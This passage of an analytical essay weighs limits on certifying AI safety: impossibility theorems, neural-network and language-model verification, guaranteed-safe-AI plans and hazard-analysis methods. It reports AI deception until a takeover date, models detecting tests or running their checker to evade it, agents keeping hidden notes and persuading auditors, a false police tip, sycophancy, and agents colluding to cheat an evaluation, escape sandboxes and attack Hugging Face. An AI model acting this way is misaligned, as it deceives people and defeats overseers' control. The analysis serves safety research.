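One of Agarwal's two reasons is computational. For a common type of network, deciding whether the output stays within set limits for every input in some range is NP-complete. No efficient method can always do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, though nobody has proved it. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability result doesn't strictly cover the language models people use, because they have fixed context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision.

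The other, statistical reason is that a tractable checker can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal gives the example of a system with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. The system takes a number x, also between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give the same output for every x outside the gap between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish them. To be sound, it has to reject both, and it is incomplete because it rejects an aligned system.

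This proof assumes that the checker can only feed the system inputs and observe the outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, and a checker that reads θ can decide by comparing it with 0.05. Even a checker limited to inputs could tell the two systems apart by trying x = 0.05. Agarwal's general bound avoids this problem by setting the pass mark after the checker has chosen its inputs, whereas a certifier normally knows the pass mark beforehand.

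Agarwal also reports an experiment on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The checker certified at most 49% of the region where the network was supposed to give a high output. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma. But the checker works from the network's parameters, not from a sample of inputs, so its failure to certify the rest can't be due to the statistical limit. The network was also only 95% accurate, so it may not have had the required property over the whole region.

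The trilemma still holds for large networks, because nobody can read off their behaviour as easily as θ and the computational argument still applies. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so a particular network may be easy to check. Agarwal advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which of the three properties they have given up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out. This advice doesn't depend on the statistical proof.

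### Honest until a later date

Certifiers of large models rely mostly on inputs and outputs. The philosopher Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, that such evidence can never show that a model is aligned. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lie after that. Both rules fit the same observations before that date. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date.

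This is correct as a point of logic, and philosophers have long known it as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) trace such problems to the need to select one explanation from a set that may be infinite, using only finite experience. The same is true of everything people learn from experience. Every observation of a bridge so far fits the theory that it will stand until noon next Tuesday and then collapse, but people reasonably cross it because they thought that theory very improbable to begin with.

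Arvan stresses that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of tests, but their number doesn't make them probable. Suppose, as one common way of assigning probabilities does, that each extra bit needed to state a rule halves its probability. A rule of the form "be honest until a given minute, and lie afterwards" needs 26 bits to pick out one minute in the next 128 years, so each such rule is very improbable. There are about 67 million (2²⁶) of those minutes, so adding up the probabilities of all these rules cancels the effect of the 26 bits. But each rule also needs bits to state "until then, and lie afterwards". If that takes 20 bits, all the rules together are about a millionth as probable as plain honesty. The 20 bits are invented, and nobody knows what probabilities training actually gives to different rules, but the calculation shows that infinitely many rules can fit the tests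 and still be improbable even when taken together.

This reply works well against an arbitrary date but less well against a rule such as "be honest while people can still correct you", which needs no date and may not be much more complicated than honesty. Arvan argues that a model with misaligned goals would have a reason to hide them, so such a rule wouldn't arise by chance. Tests also can't reproduce the most important condition, real power over humanity. No language model has had that power, so researchers can only have models simulate control of, say, critical infrastructure. How likely a model is to learn such a rule depends on how training works, which we can't work out from Goodman's riddle or the number of possible rules.

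Another reply is to look inside the model. A model that will start lying on a certain date must differ somewhere from one that won't, and its developers have all of its parameters. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that causal methods can reveal deceptive reasoning that red-teaming may miss. In activation patching, for example, researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run and see how the output changes. Arvan answers that this evidence is finite too, since researchers observe the internals only in the situations they try. That is true of activation patching, but all of the parameters are available before the date, which makes this case different from Goodman's riddle. The more serious problem is that people can't yet interpret the parameters well enough. The same paper lists difficulties of scale, uncertainty about the findings,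 and mismatches between a model's representations and human concepts. A model might also have no stored plan to lie and form one only when the opportunity came.

Arvan proposes treating AI systems as we treat people, using police, military and social practices to encourage good behaviour and deter bad. If such practices can make AI systems "adequately aligned", as Arvan suggests, people can have justified confidence in a system's alignment even though they can't prove it.

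### Yampolskiy's unverifiability

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends the strongest position. He argues that all verification leads to an infinite regress. A proof is only as reliable as whoever or whatever checked it, that checker must be checked too, and the chain typically ends with a human whose mind nobody can verify. He concludes that completely accurate verification is impossible "even in theory" and that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

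The regress is real, but it applies equally to bridges, aircraft and all of mathematics. Yampolskiy accepts this and says his own argument is unverifiable but probably correct. He also writes that probabilistic methods should give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". This concedes most of what a certifier needs, because certification requires justified confidence, not certainty. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy draw a similarly limited conclusion, that these theorems "deny 100%-guarantees for security".

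Yampolskiy also proposes, specifically about AI, that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it. He quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in software verification, as saying that a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour is by definition impossible to verify as safe. Yampolskiy supports his proposal with analogies to physics and logic rather than a proof, and Klein's remark is too strong. A chess program can make moves that surprise every grandmaster and that its own programmers can't predict, yet the programmers can be certain that every move will be legal because the software checks it against the rules.

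### One method for every program

The theorems about programs all rule out a single method that is right about every program, but they allow that someone can be right, with good reason, about a particular one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and add, "The keyword here is arbitrary." They argue that engineers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining parts with known properties in ways that preserve those properties. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that nobody can contain a powerful AI system, notes that the proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* works "only for arbitrary programs".

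Rice's theorem also applies to programmable calculators, if one ignores their limited memory. No method can tell, for every program someone might type into a calculator, whether it will ever display a zero. Some programs can still be verified, such as one that adds 20% sales tax to a price. The theorems are about methods that must give an answer for every program, but a certifier can refuse a program they can't make sense of and ask for a simpler one.

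Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that, beyond some threshold n, a fixed proof system can never prove that an individual case both complies with a policy and has Kolmogorov complexity greater than n. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan infers that no such system can certify every compliant case above the threshold. This doesn't follow, because the part the system can't prove is the complexity, and compliance may still be provable. For example, if the policy is that a car must stay below 30 kilometres an hour, an inspector can read the car's speed however complex the recording of the scene around it is.

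None of this shows that anyone can verify a large language model. Developers train such a model as a whole rather than assembling it from parts with proven properties, and it may be as hard to understand as the hardest programs the theorems cover. But the theorems don't show that it is, so that claim would need separate evidence about language models.

### Code-writing agents, self-modification and known checkers

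The theorems matter more when a certifier can't choose the program. If an agent writes a new script for every request, its gatekeeper needs one method that can check them all. Pérez-Acle's results apply if the agent's language can express any computation with no limit on running time, the rule concerns what programs visibly do, and each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. Under these conditions, the gatekeeper will either pass something unsafe or fail to clear some harmless scripts. A hospital may find a few blocked scripts acceptable.

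Running a model in a loop can also make questions about its behaviour undecidable. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so each step ends. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop, and that checking single outputs guarantees nothing about the whole run. Limiting the number of calls makes these questions decidable again, though answering them may still take far too long.

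Some systems may also rewrite themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to the change from one version to the next, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Using a second AI system as a supervisor leaves the same problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system is itself general. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but a certificate can also last if it covers a limit enforced by something the system can't alter. If every payment passes through a separate gateway that refuses amounts above $100, and the agent can't alter the gateway, the agent can keep rewriting the rest of itself without breaking the limit.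 This restricts how the system can change, but a certifier can insist on such a restriction. For a system free to rewrite everything, a certificate covers only the version that the certifier examined.

The third case is a system that has information about how its certifier will check it. In the proofs, a program contains a full copy of the checker and runs it on itself. Melo and colleagues describe an AI model that does this and then misbehaves on at least one input if the verdict is "aligned". Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must use roughly more memory than the programs it checks. A certifier can make it harder for a system to run the checker on itself by keeping the checker's code secret or by limiting the system's computing time. But a system doesn't need an exact copy of the checker to behave differently in what looks like a test, and the agent that recognised a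 demo environment in the Singaporean and Korean tests had no copy at all.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use another version of the halting argument to conclude that checking has to continue while a system runs. Validated software can do the routine checks, but people must still authorise the system's goals and any change to them. Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check. If an agent gets each step right with probability at least 0.95, given that the earlier steps were right, the chance of no mistakes is above one half for up to 13 steps (0.95¹³ is about 0.51), but this is no longer guaranteed at 14. If checks happen at least every 13 steps and each corrects 99% of the errors it meets, the chance that any check leaves an error uncorrected over 100 steps is at most 3.8%. These figures are illustrative, and the probability of getting each step right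 has to be measured while the agent works. Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action, such as deleting a database, because a later check could not undo it.

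## Proofs about particular systems

A certifier can sometimes prove that a particular system is safe, even in situations nobody has thought of. Suppose software that nobody fully understands controls a drug pump. The hazard is an overdose, which takes a flow of more than 8 millilitres an hour, and a valve limits the flow to 5. The certifier doesn't need a list of the commands the software might send, because the flow stays between 0 and 5 whatever it sends, which is too low for an overdose. In proofs of this kind, the certifier shows that everything the system can do lies in some set, and then that nothing in the set is unsafe. The set can include much that the system never does, so a certifier can often find one without understanding the system in detail.

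### Admitting some safe programs and refusing the rest

The same idea helps a gatekeeper who has to judge many programs. No checker is right about every program, but the gatekeeper may not need such a checker. The gatekeeper has to admit everything in O, the set of programs they are obliged to admit, and nothing outside P, the set of programs that obey the rule. Pérez-Acle writes this condition as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where A is the set the gatekeeper admits.

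If a hospital's agent writes its own scripts, O might be the scripts that send appointment reminders, and A could be all scripts built from ten approved commands, none of which can open a patient's record. The hospital would then give up the scripts in P that open a record but do nothing wrong with it. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a verdict can meet the condition exactly when some set between O and P has a membership test that always finishes with the right answer. If the hospital insists on admitting every safe script, O equals P and the impossibility theorems apply again.

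Programmers already work under such rules. Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a mechanism called eBPF. A verifier first reads each program and admits only those it can prove safe, so programmers have to rewrite harmless programs that it rejects. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the rule. Finding the proof may be hard, but the recipient only has to check it, which is mechanical. Hasan suggests attaching such proofs to single outputs of an AI system. The software that steers a car, for example, could supply a proof with each planned manoeuvre that the car keeps its minimum stopping distance.

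Pérez-Acle measured how often a very simple rule rejects safe machines, using small abstract machines that move from state to state. The rule admitted a machine only if none of its states performs the forbidden act. Of the 2,744 possible machines with three states, 1,850 never perform that act, and the rule admitted 71.9% of these safe machines. With five states, it admitted 47.3%. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it rejected every safe machine that had the forbidden act in a state the machine could never reach, and larger machines can have more such states. For a similar confidentiality rule, which admitted only machines that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

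Pérez-Acle points out that these losses come from the crudeness of the rule, because a computer can classify machines this small exactly by following their moves. More careful checks lose much less. Pérez-Acle's best methods correctly classified 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions as safe or unsafe, and left the rest undecided.

### Bounding a neural network

Engineers can apply the two steps to neural networks too. A network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds the results. A common type of unit, the ReLU, then replaces a negative total with zero.

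Suppose a tiny network sets the dose of a drug from a sensor reading x between 0 and 2, and the dose must never exceed 1.5. The network has two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the dose is a − b. In bound propagation, the verifier works out the range of each unit from the range of its inputs. Here a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, so the dose is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which never occur together. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range of x.

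| Reading x | a | b | Bound on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | at most 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | at most 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | at most 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | at most 1.5 |

The last three rows cover every reading, so the dose never exceeds 1.5.

A solver can instead search all cases. Each unit is either on (its total is positive) or off, and once the solver fixes which are on, the network reduces to a simple formula. Here the dose is x for readings up to 1, and x − (x − 1) = 1 for higher readings, so the largest dose is exactly 1. But the number of cases can double with every unit. Agarwal contrasts such solvers, including Reluplex and Marabou, which are exact but can take exponential time, with bound propagation, which is fast but needs a limited range of inputs. The best tools combine the two methods, computing bounds that track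 how the units depend on each other and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

A yearly competition gives an idea of how far these methods reach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

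The tools prove only narrow properties of these networks. In many of the problems, a tool must determine whether an image classifier keeps the same answer when every pixel of one particular picture changes by a tiny amount. In others, it must determine whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay within the grid's limits, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. An engineer can write down each of these properties exactly, and none requires a definition of harm. The competition also included vision transformers, which have a similar design to language models, but the researchers who supplied them had cut them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

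Even narrow guarantees are hard to obtain. One set of problems uses classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to verify. The best-verified of these labelled 83.5% of small test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the pictures that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. When the permitted change was 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% of the pictures correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5% of all the pictures.

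The verifiers are programs and have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. A certifier who relies on such a tool therefore needs evidence about the tool's reliability. The organisers include problems whose answers they already know, and they hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

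### Bounds for language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier limited to observing the model's outputs may have to try every input, and concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure it can exploit. Looking inside the model helps a little. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies how sharply the output of some parts of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, can change near given inputs, but claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

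Verifiers can do more if they fix the input. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a single prompt and bounds the probability that a model's reply satisfies a rule. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible replies form a tree whose branches have known probabilities. BEAVER follows the most probable unfinished branch first, and a separate checker judges each finished reply. Suppose the replies that passed have a total probability of 0.80 and those that failed have a total of 0.05. The remaining 0.15 belongs to unexamined branches, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.80 and 0.95. Counting passes in a random sample can't give guaranteed bounds like these, because the unexamined replies might all be bad.

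Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Even the smallest was almost 30 times the size of the largest network in the competition. The researchers counted a prompt as safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable reply. On 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, Qwen3-4B was provably safe on 142 and provably risky on 54, and the rest were undecided. Llama-3.3-70B was provably safe on one and provably risky on 279. An earlier method, from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), gives only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. Wadhwa and colleagues note that it can therefore prove a model unsafe but never safe.

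These are real proofs about large models, but each covers one prompt, one way of choosing tokens and a reply of at most 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. A model also counts as "safe" even if one reply in ten breaks the rule, which would be far too many if the rule were against leaking patients' records. The rule is whatever the checker enforces. For toxicity, the checker is another trained model, and a reply breaks the rule if that model gives it a score of at least 0.5. The proof is therefore still valid if the model insults someone and the insult scores 0.4. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees are relative to the checker.

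### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a much more ambitious plan with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how lines and generators respond to its commands, and the specification might be that the chance of a blackout stays below one in a million per year.

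The British research agency ARIA funded a programme called Safeguarded AI to build this, with Dalrymple as director. One of its original aims was to persuade people that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its output against such guarantees. In November 2025, Dalrymple dropped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems for the work, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme moved £18 million from that part to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. By May 2026, its new director, Ammann, had concluded that international agreement on gatekeepers was unlikely to come in time (*Safeguarded AI*). The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One early idea was a provably correct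 firewall to protect connections between parts of the power or water supply.

Those reasons concern timing and politics, so the change of plan is weak evidence against the original idea. A more basic objection is that nobody can model physical and social harm well enough for a proof to mean much. A power grid depends on the weather, on ageing equipment and on what its operators do when an alarm sounds. Modelling how a million people will change after a year of talking to the same assistant is even harder.

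A defender can reply that the world model needn't be accurate, as long as it is broad enough to include what really happens. If an engineer doesn't know how fast a line heats up, the model can allow every plausible rate, and a proof that holds for all of them holds for the true one. Ammann's programme aims for modelling languages that can express this kind of ignorance, including cases where nobody knows the probabilities. But a broader model includes more ways for things to go wrong. A proof may still succeed for the line, because physics limits the range of rates. Any model of the assistant broad enough to trust would probably include some users who come to depend on it and suffer, which would make a proof impossible. Ammann makes a related concession about models of epidemics, ecosystems and economies, which the programme may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.

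The specification is also difficult to write. Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This resembles the counterfactual account of harm, and someone still has to decide which outcomes are harmful and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann considers it an open problem how the people affected can make these choices when their preferences conflict or are only partly known.

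### Three gaps that a valid proof leaves

A proof can be entirely correct and the system can still hurt someone, in three different ways.

The specification may leave out a harm. The tiny network above never gives a dose over 1.5, but it gives no drug at all when the reading is 0, and a patient who needs the drug may die. The proof is correct, but the specification set no minimum dose. Pérez-Acle similarly warns that the forbidden operation in his own theorems is "a specified event, not a model of harm". The argument from the missing list is about this gap, and more mathematics won't close it. Someone has to think of the missing harm, or choose a specification broad enough to exclude it even if nobody has thought of it.

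The model may also not match the world. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a drone, but the verifier analyses only a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. In another set, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, which a second network generates from four numbers. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two must represent everything else in the surroundings. If real rain produces an image that the second network can't generate, the proof doesn't cover it. The computer can differ from the model too, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real processors round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine and not on another. Comparing the model's predictions with real flights or real images can narrow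 the gap between the model and the world.

The third gap is between the verified part and the whole system in use. A payment gateway that provably refuses every amount above $100 gives little protection if the agent also has a company credit card number. A proof may also no longer apply once developers update the model or change its settings. Ammann notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them and "not some other system". Inspecting the installation can provide that reason.

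Verification can still be very useful in practice. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which software with formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (a very small operating-system core), withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The attackers could use routes that the proofs didn't cover, so their failure is evidence about the whole system that the proofs alone couldn't provide.

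### What cheaper proofs change

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, calls formal verification the gold standard for correct software, but says that until recently it was too expensive for almost everyone. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

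The proof checker Rocq checks every step mechanically and rejects a faulty proof, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines or trust that Claude got them right. Language models can also write verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a neural-network verifier in two months with Claude's help, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong answers.

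When proofs take little effort, a certifier can realistically demand one for the ordinary software around an AI system, such as a payment gateway or the code that controls access to records. Mistakes in a specification also become easier to correct. If a hospital discovers that its rules omit diagnoses in email attachments, it can add a rule and have the software proved again, where it might once have waited years or not bothered. But the libraries in Anthropic's project are conventional programs, and a proof about the gateway does not show what the language model behind it will attempt.

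Making proofs easier to produce does not settle what to prove. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. OpenNET (2026), a Russian news site about open-source software, reports that the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it fails. The proofs extended those tests to every input within the limit, and Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process that the tests had missed. But the proofs covered the same kinds of failure that programmers had already decided to test for, so a library that turned every "yes" in a medical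 file into a "no" could pass.

Mistakes like that one are logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its programmers took for granted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A fuller specification can exclude some of them. Claude proved that the part of Linux that handles zlib, a common format for compressed data, conforms to the published standard, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. The proof was possible because engineers had written the standard decades earlier.

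Where no standard exists, a language model can suggest rules, and Anthropic's researchers have had some success using models to look for logic bugs directly. A person still has to judge whether the suggested rules are the ones that matter, particularly if the same model writes both the rules and the proofs, since it could choose rules that are easy to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proving, and wants tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. How much such reviews can achieve depends on how often careful people who try to list every possible failure miss the one that happens.

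## Hazard lists compared with the accidents that followed

The best evidence on how often careful people fail to foresee an accident comes from chemical plants. Teams there have written hazard lists systematically since the late 1960s, and when a plant explodes, investigators can check whether its list included the explosion.

### HAZOP reviews

The standard method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators goes through a plant's drawings one section at a time, combining quantities such as flow, pressure or temperature with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "no flow" in the pipe that brings cooling water to a reactor, the team would ask what might stop the water, what the reactor would then do and what would prevent an accident. They may realise that a failed pump would let the reactor overheat, and recommend an alarm or a second pump.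 The guide words make it harder to skip a question, but the answers still come from the team's experience and imagination.

Hazard lists are often incomplete. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, cite studies that checked after an incident whether anyone had predicted it. They write that these studies commonly find that reviewers had identified only half of the important scenarios. This is a rough summary of other people's results, but it fits the general opinion in the field. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP doesn't guarantee completeness.

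Researchers can also compare one review with another, without waiting for an accident. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) compared the results of real HAZOP reviews in the oil and gas industry with those of a "cold eyes" review, in which people with a fresh view of the plant ask structured what-if questions. The methods differed in how well they identified hazards. The paper criticises companies that treat a review as a formality, since they cannot manage hazards they do not know about.

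Comparing two hazard lists for the same plant puts an upper limit on how complete either can be. Suppose two teams each list 30 hazards, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 45, so neither team found more than two thirds of the total. The second team found 15 of the first team's 30 hazards. If those 30 were no easier for it to find than any others, this suggests that it found about half of all the hazards. The plant would then have about 60 hazards, 15 of which both teams missed. The real total is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

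### What hindsight can and can't show

If half of the accidents were missing from the lists, the lists may still have included well over half of the hazards. Companies put safeguards on the hazards they know about, so the hazards they missed cause more than their share of accidents. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards, the team lists 90 of them, and safeguards make each of those 90 ten times less likely to cause an accident. The listed hazards then cause 9 accidents for every 10 caused by the unlisted ones. So 10 out of every 19 accidents come from hazards that were not on the list, although the list was 90% complete. More effective safeguards would make that share even larger.

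Comparing a hazard list with later accidents can also make the list look better than it is, because this only reveals gaps that have already led to an accident. If the team missed an accident that happens once in 10,000 years, such a study is unlikely to reveal the omission, even if that accident would be the worst of all. Investigators also have to judge what counts as a prediction. If the list includes "loss of cooling" and the accident began when a tired operator closed the wrong valve, one investigator may say that the team foresaw it and another that they didn't.

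Studies that start from accidents also leave out the plants that had none, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous it is to run a plant with an incomplete hazard list. Many safeguards work against causes that nobody foresaw. A pressure-relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure is too high, whatever made it rise. The evidence from chemical plants is good support for the premise that experts can't list every hazard, even for a system much simpler than a general-purpose AI model. But for these two reasons, it only weakly supports the conclusion that nobody can justifiably be confident in a system whose list has gaps.

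### STPA and the commands that control a system

Cameron and colleagues argue that only an approach covering the whole system, including its people and procedures, can provide completeness. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is one attempt at this, and engineers in aviation, rail and defence already use it. Instead of asking which part might break, they ask how the people and machines that control a system might make it unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

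1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. For each dangerous case, work out how it could come about.

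A patient may suffer even when a drug pump works properly. This can happen if nobody gives the command to stop the pump, if a nurse gives it while the patient still needs the drug, or if it comes an hour late.

Mylius applied the method to a hypothetical AI company that lets an agent do research on its confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mylius found several ways the safeguards could fail. The security team might notice an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because the research was commercially urgent. A command to wipe the agent's memory might fail without anyone noticing, or the agent might keep notes in ordinary files that survive the wipe. The agent might also persuade the person auditing its work to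 approve something suspicious. Someone reviewing only the software would probably miss the commercial pressure and the persuadable auditor.

But Mylius took the 18 hazards from an assumed account of the threats, not from STPA, and followed one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then used STPA to derive the dangerous commands and the ways they could arise. If the people at the first stage don't think of a kind of harm, the later stages give them little reason to look for it. In the third stage, analysts ask questions about every arrow in the diagram, so they don't ask about any connection the diagram leaves out.

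Mylius also did not test how many failures the method misses. The earlier safety case used for comparison was never meant to be exhaustive, and the system was only an illustration, so there were no later accidents to check against. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. The most encouraging result comes from a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a hindsight estimate too, but it suggests that the method finds problems that matter. As of 2025, the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks described workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but Mylius found none that included a systematic method for identifying hazards.

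### A false tip, a flattering chatbot and a break-in

AI developers have now reported enough incidents to compare with the hazards they had listed beforehand. During an automated test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

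Anthropic's instructions banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal details and sending anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", in the company's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the false homicide tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

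This harm was unlisted only in the sense that one set of instructions omitted it. People have long known that it is wrong to give the police false information about a murder, and many would call it destructive. A conservative rule against submitting anything to a real website would have prevented it without anyone having to foresee false murder tips, though it would also have blocked harmless forms. Anthropic has since gone further and switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

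In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that no test in the launch process measured it. The tests OpenAI did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

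OpenAI had listed this harm but had not measured it or turned it into a test that could stop a launch, so a longer list wouldn't have helped. The list may also have been out of date, because the company had paid less attention to the use that made the fault dangerous. OpenAI says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

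The most serious of the three incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in the evaluation. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined.

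Fourteen months before the attack, OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update listed cyberattacks among the severe harms the company checks for before releasing its most advanced models. Mylius's 18 hazards, published ten months before the attack, include an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels. The harm was listed but still happened because the barriers meant to contain the agents failed. Even a detailed list might have had a gap, because knowing that a model can hack doesn't mean foreseeing that hundreds of agents will cooperate to cheat in a test and attack another company in the process. As with the tired operator and the valve, whether anyone "predicted" the accident depends on how specific a prediction has to be.

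### How much of the record is about missing lists

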